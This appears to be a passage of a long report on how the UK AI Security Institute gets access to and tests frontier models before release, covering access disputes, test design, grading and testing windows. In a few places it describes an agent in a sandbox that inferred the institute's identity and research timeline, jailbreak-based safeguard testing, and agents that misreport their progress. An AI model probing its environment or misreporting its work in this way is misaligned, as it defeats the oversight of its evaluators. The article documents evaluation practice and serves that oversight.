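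The two posts come from the companies and present their cooperation as a success, so they are better evidence of what the companies shared than of what they held back. Both mainly cover safeguards and give less detail on the terms on which the institute measures a new model's dangerous abilities.

### Joint testing with the US counterpart

The institute often tests models with its US counterpart. In a memorandum of April 2024, AISI and the US AI Safety Institute agreed to test models jointly, exchange staff and share access to models. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* presented the agreement as following through on the Bletchley summit. When the US institute made its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August, it planned to give the companies feedback jointly with AISI, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign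 Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The two bodies tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together before release, and NIST, the US standards agency, described the 2025 work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems as a partnership with the UK institute. A later technology agreement between the two governments, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, includes a clause on the two bodies' work on measurement, standards, the capabilities of advanced models and staff exchanges, but it does not repeat the promise to share access to models. Joint work continued, and in July 2026 the two bodies published an assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* named as a partner the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards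 for Super Intelligence, which appears to be the US body's newest name. The partnership did not protect British access in September 2026, when US officials asked companies to hold models back until American testers had seen them.

### What the institute offers in return

A company that shares an unreleased model risks a leak, from which competitors could learn that the model exists, how good it is and how to break it. To reduce that risk, the institute gives each main AI company a code name and each pre-deployment exercise another, according to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024. Staff use these names in technical set-up and messages about the tests, so that people outside the testing team cannot easily tell whose model the institute is testing. The institute also divides its staff into groups with different levels of access. Each group has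 a list of named members, who see only what their role requires.

Government rules for commercially sensitive information also apply, and the institute hires specialists to attack its own systems to find weaknesses. It has to protect more than commercial secrets, because its testers learn how to remove safeguards and draw out harmful abilities, and their work can produce a system more dangerous than the one the company lent them.

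The institute has since found gaps in its own security that would matter to a company deciding whether to share an unreleased model. In April 2026 it reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the organisation's name, identified a human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The institute did not report that the agent had found any company's secrets, but a research timeline is close to the kind of information the code names are meant to hide. In July the institute used frontier models to look for faulty settings on the same platform. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident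 that summer, and that by 1 October it had tightened its controls enough to resume most evaluation.

Companies also get findings they can use before release. The institute attacked an OpenAI prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI described it as an ongoing collaboration not tied to any one launch. Anthropic likewise gave access at various stages of development. This suits the companies, because a serious fault is easier to fix in a prototype than in a product with a launch date. Some of the institute's testing now runs before, during and after a release, which makes the phrase "pre-deployment test" less precise.

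The companies receive some expertise that would be hard to buy. Anthropic says government testers usefully combine knowledge of machine learning with expertise in cyber security, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. The companies also get a tester that has no power to punish them. In October 2026 the institute repeated that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

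### What the institute asked for in 2024

In the October 2024 post, the institute also asked for what it thought good testing needed: a helpful-only model alongside the version meant for release, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and access to fine-tuning. By September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had both met the first two requests for at least some of their models.

The institute had also asked for regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the company staff who knew the model best. It wanted to learn how to get the most out of the model, which safeguards the company planned and what the company's own tests had found. OpenAI and the institute met roughly once a week between May and August 2025, and OpenAI built special configurations for testing in response to the results. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open during critical phases and held frequent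 technical sessions. Neither company says it shared its internal capability results, which the institute had wanted to use to calibrate its own. Anthropic did share reports on its safeguards.

To protect the integrity of its evaluations, the institute asked companies for non-logging guarantees, which are promises not to keep records of what testers type into a model. There is no published sign that the companies gave them. If a company stored the questions, it could train a later model on them, even by accident, and that model's scores would partly measure whether it had seen the test before. Some of the questions may also touch on national security.

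The request is hard to reconcile with the rest of the relationship. To repair a safeguard, a developer has to see how the attack worked, and OpenAI used the institute's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitors. Secrecy matters more for questions about biology or hacking that the institute wants to reuse on the next model. The private agreements could set different logging rules for the two kinds of test, and perhaps they already do. In 2024 the institute said only that it needed to work out with companies how much to share without "revealing our full testing methodology".

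It also wanted a shared standard for dangerous capabilities and agreement on what a company should do when a model crosses a threshold. Two years later it was still inviting developers to help establish best practice, which it hoped could eventually inform formal technical standards.

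## Which major models were released without prior UK testing in 2025 and 2026?

At least two major models reached users in 2025 and 2026 before the institute had tested them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and shared it with the institute afterwards. In September 2026 Anthropic supplied Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations but not to the institute. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol may also have been released without UK testing, because both came out in the month when the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers. Neither company commented when reporters asked.

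There may be other, undisclosed cases. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's copy of the parliamentary record, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders therefore learn of a missed test only if the company, an official or a leaker reveals it.

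### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental". It published no details of its safety testing that day and did not answer a journalist who asked whether governments had tested the model. Months later, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared the model with the institute and with outside specialists including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google acknowledged that the institute received it only after the release, so the evidence is firmer than in most disputes about access.

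The admission came as TIME was reporting on an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, released the letter on 29 August. It was signed by 60 parliamentarians from several parties, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a peer who campaigns on digital rights. PauseAI's members had emailed their MPs asking them to sign, so the number of signatures partly reflects the group's organising. The signatories accused Google DeepMind of violating international pledges, and said that releasing the model without an account of its safety testing set "a dangerous precedent".

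Google and other developers had made most of these pledges at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to report publicly on those risks, and to explain how, if at all, governments were involved in the testing. They did not promise to give every model to the British institute. Google's failure to publish a safety report at launch therefore comes closer to a breach than its delay in sharing the model with the institute.

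Whether Google broke the pledges also depends on what "deployment" means. Google regarded the March version as a trial before the general release in June. On that view, the company had not yet deployed the model in March, and the institute may have received it before deployment. This view has some merit because developers change trial versions in response to what users find, and a safety report on an early version may be out of date by the time the final one appears.

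The campaigners replied that a company deploys a model when the public can use it, whatever the company calls it. This definition is better for the institute's purposes, because anyone who wanted to misuse Gemini 2.5 Pro could do so from March. Otherwise, any company could postpone a test by labelling its model "experimental".

Google seems to have changed its practice with Gemini 3. In the January 2026 question, the parliamentarian treated it as known that Google DeepMind had given the institute the model before deployment. Narayan neither confirmed nor corrected this in reply.

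### Claude Mythos 5.1

Mythos is a line of Anthropic models with unusually strong hacking abilities. Anthropic announced the first in April 2026, but considered it too dangerous for general release and gave it to a limited number of organisations. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and published its findings six days after the announcement. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, a related Anthropic model, before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange).

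Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, restricting Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, the industry group it had formed around the original model. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1 for testing before launch, although comparable American organisations had. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarised the report without independently verifying it. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Some British officials feared that American developers were turning protectionist. Others feared that reviews of frontier AI would become "the sole province of Washington", in the words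 of Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

The fears rest on unnamed sources, but Anthropic and the institute have both stated on the record that the model was limited to US organisations. In its launch announcement, quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic wrote that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the American government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, then acknowledged the institute's lack of access in a letter to Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. According to The Indian Express, the institute said in the letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

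In a letter of 7 September, Byrne had already complained that the institute took almost two months to respond to his committee's request for a meeting, and then offered a date in the parliamentary recess (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He did not mention Mythos 5.1. The MPs wanted to find out how well the voluntary system was working, and the institute was having trouble getting a model from Anthropic at the time.

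De Zoete also told Byrne that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The Cabinet Office gave the same example when reporters asked about Anthropic, and added that the institute continued to work closely with the company. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked the Prime Minister in the Commons about the newspaper's report, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

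Anthropic has not publicly explained why it left the institute out, and Bloomberg reported that it did not tell the institute why either. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the decision to the White House request that Politico reported on 24 September, but the other reports do not make this connection, and Anthropic launched the model more than three weeks before Politico's report. The American government probably had some influence. In June it had imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that cut off foreign users, and it lifted those on Fable 5 in July. Anthropic does not seem to have singled out Britain, because the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also without Mythos 5.1 and had only just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks.

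### Was Mythos 5.1 the first?

According to The Next Web, the Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. But Google conceded that the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 without a British test. Claude 3 also contradicts the narrower claim in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing.

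The newspaper's claim is easier to defend if "kept from" means a deliberate refusal by a company that had an established practice of sharing. In early 2024 Anthropic and the institute were still working out how to run such tests, and Google eventually gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro. By September 2026 Anthropic had been giving the institute unreleased models for more than two years.

The institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 even after launch, which was new and matters more than whether the model was first. After Claude 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro launched, the institute could test the public products like anyone else, but Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 in Britain. The model's users and American testers could therefore learn things about it that the British government could not check.

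### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. Its sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cyber security policy. The next day an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

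Accounts of the reason differ slightly. According to Stan, the White House wanted American systems to be secure before partners received the models. Business Standard, which carried Bloomberg's story, wrote that it wanted the models themselves to be secure. Stan's version makes sense for models that are good at hacking, since US agencies would gain time to fix their own networks, but selling a model to the public exposes those networks far more than letting an allied government test it.

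A senior American official, also unnamed, gave Politico a blunter explanation: "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If the official was right, the policy could explain Mythos 5.1 too. It would also mean that American officials reviewed GPT-6 Astra before the institute tested it, which is possible but unconfirmed.

The models most directly affected were probably Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. ITPro reported that American officials wanted to review the new models before international partners received them, and that Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. However, it wrote in its headline only that the companies "could" withhold models, and neither company replied to its questions. The institute therefore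 probably had no early access to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, but this is not confirmed. Once they were on sale, it could test them through the ordinary interface, but without the unprotected versions that companies lend under private agreements.

The British government did not deny the request. It said the institute was still working closely with the US government and with OpenAI and Anthropic, and officials played down the effect. The news was awkward for the prime minister, who had spent that week at the United Nations in New York promoting the institute as a leader in AI safety. Reuters later noted, in the report The Indian Express carried, that ministers had never confirmed any loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1.

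### The reversal, and access since October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request. American developers could now give the institute early access without going against the White House, according to Reuters' summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Two days before the report, Trump's new AI task force had told developers they must report security incidents involving their models, so the White House may have been softening its opposition to AI safety measures more generally.

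Narayan said in London the next day that Britain had worked with the American government to "retain" the institute's access to the most powerful models before release. His word "retain" implied that the institute had never lost this access. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, but he credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, although he would not promise that the arrangement would last.

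The only model Narayan named as under evaluation was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Politico had reported a request to OpenAI and Anthropic only. His statement is therefore good evidence that the institute was working on a new frontier model in October, but it provides little evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic had started sharing again.

Better evidence about OpenAI came in December. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that its testers had access to both models and to the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI told reporters that the institute had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before it went on sale in mid-November (TRT Haber). OpenAI therefore shared at least one major unreleased model with the institute within about five weeks of the reversal.

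Neither Anthropic nor the institute has announced that British testers have received Mythos 5.1 or seen a later Anthropic model before release. The government does not comment on individual tests, so the institute may have received one of these models privately.

| Model | Release | Did the institute test it first? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public, labelled experimental, March 2025 | No | Google, on the record |
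| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Limited to US organisations, September 2026 | No | Anthropic's announcement and de Zoete's letter |
| GPT-6 Astra | Began in September 2026 | Yes, before public release | De Zoete's letter and the Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol | 22 September 2026 | Unknown, probably not | Unnamed sources on the US request |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Limited, autumn 2026 | Unclear; tests were under way on 12 October | Narayan's speech |
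| GPT-6.2 Astra | Public, November 2026 | Yes | OpenAI |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, two policy writers, say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the interruption lasted 17 days. They seem to have counted from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. The White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it, and Britain had lacked access to Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, so the institute probably went without some models for longer.

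### How much should the institute depend on early access?

Some analysts had expected this kind of trouble. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come", and thought it "unserious" for Britain to build an AI strategy on the institute beyond the next two years. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Washington could therefore see a British-led network of testing bodies that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

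The reversal a month later shows that the outcome McBride forecast is not inevitable, but his reasoning still holds. Access now depends on the consent of both the company and the White House, and either can withdraw it. Disputes unrelated to testing can also affect access. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get software earlier if it regulated online speech less heavily.

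Cavanaugh and Camilleri take a milder view than McBride. They think the institute has been highly effective but can no longer take privileged access for granted, and that it should develop work that needs less of it. They propose that the institute support a British industry of firms that test and certify AI systems. Its Inspect software could become the common tool, and the institute could help set the standard that firms must meet before they test AI for critical infrastructure. The national accreditation body would then certify the firms that qualify. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the institute would need a wider mandate to support this industry. They also want more research into identifying AI agents and tracing what they do, and they warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff.

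The main argument for keeping early access central is that some benefits are available only before release. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the institute's tests had found a large number of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed before launch (Parallel Parliament). A certification scheme or a research programme would not have done that. Narayan is the minister responsible and named no particular flaw, but the claim is credible because both companies have described fixes of this kind.

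Early access also gives the institute much of its influence. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from CEPA, an American think tank on transatlantic policy, bases its argument for a British role in setting standards largely on the institute's evaluation of Mythos. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said the same evaluation had made many other countries keen to learn from the institute, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Kendall wanted to work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. That could reduce Britain's diplomatic dependence on Washington, but none of those countries can give the institute an unreleased American model, and they would probably be less interested in the institute if it lost access.

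Excluding the British institute from testing Mythos 5.1 could also hurt the United States. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that the institute has more overall capacity than its US counterpart. The Star reported in May that the British body had about £360 million in government funding, while the American one would receive about $10 million this year. The newspaper did not say how many years the British figure covers, so the annual gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, but it is still large. Excluding the better-funded tester makes little sense if American officials want a dangerous model examined thoroughly before criminals get it. This may be partly why the White House changed its mind, although no official has said so.

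Testing models after release would make the institute less dependent on early access, but it would still depend on the companies almost as much. Its most informative tests need versions of a model with the safeguards off, and only the developer can supply these for a closed model. The December results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, depended on the company's willingness to disable the model's cyber safeguards. The institute can run such tests without the developer's help only on open-weight models, and the best of these are several months behind the best closed models.

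The government still supports testing new models and gave the institute extra money in the October Budget. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported a further £100 million for a national laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. Its work may depend less on American developers, but ministers presented it as a separate project.

Others want a law. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie noted that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and argued that the case for keeping that promise was much stronger after Mythos.

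A law would have helped less in September 2026 than its supporters suggest. Britain's strongest power over a foreign company is control of access to the British market, and Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there, so a rule requiring a test before sale would not have applied to that model. The rule could have applied to Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic would then have had to choose between a British order to share the model and an American request to hold it back.

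## What does a test cover, and how much time does the institute get?

When a company shares a model in time, the institute usually tests how well it can hack, how much it could help with chemical or biological weapons, whether it can carry out long tasks alone, and how well its safeguards hold. In October 2024 the institute estimated that its quickest tests would take one to two weeks, including checks, and its most thorough ones several weeks. Developers have not always allowed that long, and in 2025 the institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

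### The list of risks

The institute's first list of testing areas, from February 2024, had four headings: misuse, autonomous systems, societal impacts and safeguards. Misuse covered help for people who want to do harm with chemical or biological weapons or cyber-attacks. Autonomous systems covered models that act online with little supervision, including any ability to copy themselves, deceive people or build more capable models. Societal impacts covered effects on individuals and society. According to UK AISI, the list drew on a government discussion paper and on talks with industry and academics. By October the institute was also favouring subjects, such as national security, on which a government has expertise that outsiders lack.

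The societal impacts work changed the most. At first it included bias, and one early experiment tested whether a language model gave different career advice to teenagers from different backgrounds. When researchers told the model that a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, it recommended a career as a diplomat 93% of the time. When they described the parents as less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested historian instead. By October 2024 the team had added criminal misuse and social destabilisation.

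In May 2025, three months after the institute was renamed, its *Our Research Agenda* listed six risks: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. None covers bias, which ministers had ruled out. "Dual-use science" seems to be a broader name for the chemical and biological work, which the institute declined to describe in the agenda. In October 2026 the institute's blog still filed such work under the old name, "Chem-Bio".

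The institute now treated criminal misuse as a separate category with its own tests. With other parts of government, it wrote a large set of requests for help with crime, such as how to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing. A language model then classified each answer as "substantial" help, "unsubstantial" help or a refusal. If many answers counted as substantial, the developer had not trained the model to refuse reliably. The institute acknowledged that the test was limited. It used only text and single-message requests, whereas a determined criminal would rephrase and try again.

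Research on persuasion, deception and emotional attachment to chatbots moved under the heading of human influence. Societal resilience, new in 2025, covers the effects of widespread AI use, such as excessive reliance on it or disruption to jobs. Researchers can study these effects through interviews and usage data, but could hardly measure them in a model that nobody is using yet.

The agenda moved safeguards from the list of risks to a list of solutions. The second list also included control (limiting the damage a model could do if it worked against its operators) and alignment (getting models to behave as intended). By mid-2026 UK AISI was again presenting all these subjects in a single list of research areas.

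A single exercise covers only some of the listed areas. In April 2024 the institute tested public models on cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomy, but mentioned no tests of societal impacts. Its joint exercise with the US institute on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet later that year covered biology, cyber-attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The UK institute did not publish its biology results. By 2025 it was also testing for criminal misuse before and after release, but it has not promised to run every kind of test on every model.

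### One exercise from start to finish

To choose a model to test, the institute uses the risk estimates described earlier and looks for models likely to match or beat the best general-purpose models available. In 2024 it suggested a more ambitious scheme of testing a model during training whenever the model passed the previous best, and again after release whenever the developer added an important feature or outsiders found a new way to improve the model's performance.

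AISI does most of the design work before it has the model. It calls this preregistration, a term from medicine and psychology, where researchers record their methods before they see any data so that they cannot later choose the analysis that gives the most striking result. Staff write down the risk they are investigating, the tasks, the scoring rules, the comparisons they will make and how they will elicit the model's capabilities. They also draft the report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers review all of this, and staff begin connecting the model to the test system only after the plan is approved.

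Preregistration saves time, because the institute can start running tests it has already checked when the model arrives. It should also discourage staff from changing the question to fit the results. Scientists often publish their preregistered plans, but the institute keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the results. Outsiders therefore can't compare the final report with the plan.

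Some of the work can't be finished until the institute has the model, above all the final prompts, tools and jailbreaks. US AISI and UK AISI described this stage in their joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they tested before Anthropic released it. Staff first ran the tests on a "development set" of practice tasks. They read the results by hand, looking for faults that might have held the model back, and adjusted the prompts and the test environment before running the full set.

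The practice tasks are separate because testers would overstate a model's ability if they spent a week finding the prompt that worked best on twenty hacking tasks and then reported the score on those same twenty. With separate tasks, the score measures how well the prompt works on tasks it wasn't tuned for. The separation in the 2024 exercise was not perfect, because staff fixed a few bugs in the real test tasks when they reviewed the results.

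During elicitation, testers also adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and give the agent tools suited to the task. For the 2024 hacking tasks, these included software that turns a compiled program back into readable code. Where a real attacker could easily tell whether an attempt had worked, the testers let the agent keep trying until it succeeded or ran out of time.

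The institute has become fairly good at eliciting what models can do. In May 2025 it claimed that its own agent held the best result on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, and ranked third among general-purpose agents on a well-known test of software repair. It also said that it had fine-tuned some companies' private models through privileged access, but did not name the companies. But the appendix to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), published that December, says that the institute often had no access to fine-tuning and did not always build special scaffolds, so it may have underestimated what the models could do.

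### Scores, graders and comparisons

Models do not give the same answer every time, so testers run each task repeatedly, and the way they combine the attempts can change a score greatly. For many of the 2024 tasks, the two institutes reported the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in a fixed number of attempts. In the *Trends Report*, the British institute instead averaged the success rate over ten attempts at each task. If a model has a one-in-five chance of solving a task on each attempt, its average success rate is 20%, but its chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The at-least-once rate is a better guide to what a patient attacker could do, if the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked, while the average is better for judging whether anyone could rely on the model.

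The number of tasks also limits precision. The institute measures uncertainty with the standard error, which is the spread of scores across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If the spread is 0.4, the standard error is four percentage points with 100 tasks and ten with 16. Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, because a different set of equally suitable tasks would have produced a somewhat different score.

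The institute can score a capture-the-flag task automatically, but grading an open question about a laboratory procedure takes judgement. Experts write a rubric for each question, listing what a full or partial answer must contain, and a language model uses it to grade the answers. The institute checks the model's scores against those of human experts and rewrites the model's instructions where they disagree. Without this check, testers might mistake a grader's bias for an improvement in the tested models' biology skills. For example, a grader that rewarded long, confident answers would favour newer models that write in that style. In 2025 the institute introduced a statistical method for assessing how reliable such graders are.

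Some tasks are too hard for any current model, and a score of zero doesn't show how close a model is to succeeding, so the institute wants its hardest tasks to award partial marks or include milestones. In 2024 it also began work on thresholds that would specify in advance which results should trigger action by the developer.

A score means little without something to compare it with. On the institute's question sets, people with doctorates scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. A model that scored 45% in biology would therefore have beaten the experts, although 45% would be a poor mark in most exams. To make such a comparison, testers must choose whether people may use the internet, how long they have, and whether to give them a reason to try hard. If the worry is that a beginner with bad intentions could use the model, beginners are a better comparison than experts.

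The institute also compares new models with older ones, and regularly runs its automated tests on public models to keep those scores up to date. The two institutes compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, all of which were already public. They had tuned their agents mainly for the two Claude models, so the comparison could overstate the new model's ability relative to the OpenAI models. The testers accepted this because they wanted to know whether the new model might be significantly more dangerous, and overestimating its ability was safer than underestimating it. They warned that the comparison is of little use to a customer choosing between products.

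Testers also need to look at how an agent reached its score. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* acknowledged that pass rates were the main statistic in the institute's pre-deployment reports and explained what they leave out. Two models with the same pass rate may behave very differently, for example if one takes more disruptive actions or misreports its progress. A software bug can also make an agent fail a task it could have solved. Reading the transcripts, which record what an agent did step by step, helps testers notice both problems, but a long run produces more text than anyone can read closely. The institute has written software to help, including Transect, a tool released in autumn 2026.

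Finally, the institute reports to the developer. The two institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The institute does not guarantee that its feedback is accurate.

### The three tiers

In October 2024 the institute described a system it was piloting to fit its tests into a short period. The system has three tiers, and a worrying or surprising result in one tier triggers the next.

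Tier 1, which the institute called light testing, is automated and covers many subjects quickly. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. The institute warned that they are not very accurate and may miss a model's best performance. Tier 2, standard testing, follows if a model seems to be a relevant advance on earlier ones in a dangerous field. Staff then do elicitation by hand, develop new attacks, look closely at individual successes and failures, and bring in some expert red teaming. This takes one to two weeks. Tier 3, elevated testing, is for large jumps in ability or worrying results in Tier 2. It includes full expert red teaming and sometimes human uplift studies, and can take several weeks.

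The institute described the tiers as a work in progress and its "ideal end state", so not every exercise since then will have followed them. One of the time estimates for Tier 1 includes checks and a report, but the estimates for the other two tiers seem to cover only the tests.

As an invented example, suppose a developer shares a model three weeks before launch. In the first week, testers connect the model, tune their prompts on practice tasks and run the Tier 1 tests in every subject. The chemistry and biology scores are close to those of earlier models, so the testers run no further tests in those subjects and spend the second week checking the results. The hacking scores are much higher than before, so the testers also start Tier 2 hacking tests. If those take one week, the testers can use the third week to check their findings and tell the developer, which might just have time to repair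 a filter. If they take two weeks, the developer won't get the results until launch day.

Tier 3 would not fit in the three weeks. The testers could finish it after release or ask for a delay, which the developer could refuse. They could also start expert red teaming on the first day if the developer's own results already suggested a large jump in capability. The institute asks companies to share those results partly because having them at the start could save one of the three weeks.

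### How long developers allow

Few figures for testing time on individual models have been published, and some are indirect. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic, that the institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Elsewhere, the paper gives the figure as one week and says that outside evaluators also had a week to test the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. For the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the UK and US institutes said only that they had a "limited period of access".

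| Model | Status when the institute tested it | Stated length of the window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Unreleased, 2024 | None | US AISI and UK AISI |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (safeguards) | Unreleased, from May 2025 | No fixed window; releases followed in July and August | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unreleased, 2025 | Less than a week, or one week | Charnock and colleagues, citing Anthropic |
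| Claude Mythos Preview | Limited release, April 2026 | None | The Star |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unreleased, 2026 | None | Government spokesperson in IT Pro |

The institute's findings on Mythos Preview came six days after Anthropic announced the model, but the tests may have taken longer because the institute may have had the model for some time before the announcement. The length of the GPT-6 Astra tests is also unclear, because the government spokesperson said only that the institute had tested the model "last week", before its public release. The long period for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 isn't comparable with the others, because OpenAI was repairing its safeguards while the institute attacked them.

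These gaps make it impossible to tell whether testing periods have become longer or shorter since 2024. The government says it does not comment on individual tests because of commercial and security sensitivities. Once a model is on sale, though, the institute could probably publish the number of days it had for testing without revealing a trade secret.

The best available benchmark for a reasonable testing window is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with EU law. Under the code, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most model evaluations. The institute's first two tiers of tests would take roughly that long if run one after the other with time for checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's window would have been enough for the Tier 1 tests but not for the checks and the report.

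Charnock and colleagues argued that evaluators with three weeks or less usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they cannot design new tests, build special scaffolds or repeat tests that failed. This applies less to the institute than to many outside evaluators, since preregistration moves most of the design work to before testing starts. But the institute can't do elicitation without the model. The two institutes conceded in 2024 that, because their time was limited, users would probably find better techniques than they had.

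A long testing window can delay a launch and take up the developer's staff time, and the model may change so much that the results no longer describe the version on sale. Charnock and colleagues suggested that deeper access could partly make up for a short window. For example, if a developer reveals the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer, testers can estimate the model's performance from fewer runs.

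### Testing an earlier version

To get more time, the institute proposed in October 2024 to do most of its testing on a "proxy" model, an earlier version similar enough to the one the developer meant to release. It could then spend several weeks on Tier 2 and Tier 3 tests before the final version existed.

One way to do this would be to repeat the Tier 1 tests on the final model. If its scores matched the proxy's, the testers could assume their deeper findings still held. If it did much better, they would have to repeat some of the work. The institute said it did not yet know how to validate such results or what "similar" should mean. Two versions with equal scores on a broad set of questions might still differ in a skill the questions did not cover. The method would probably work better for abilities than for safeguards, because a developer can change a filter or a refusal policy in the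 final days without changing what the model knows.

It isn't clear whether the institute formally adopted the proposal, but some later work resembles it. The institute's alignment tests in 2025 included a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and its work with OpenAI that summer began with prototypes. The *Trends Report* confirms that companies sometimes give the institute checkpoints before release.

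### The computing effort behind each test

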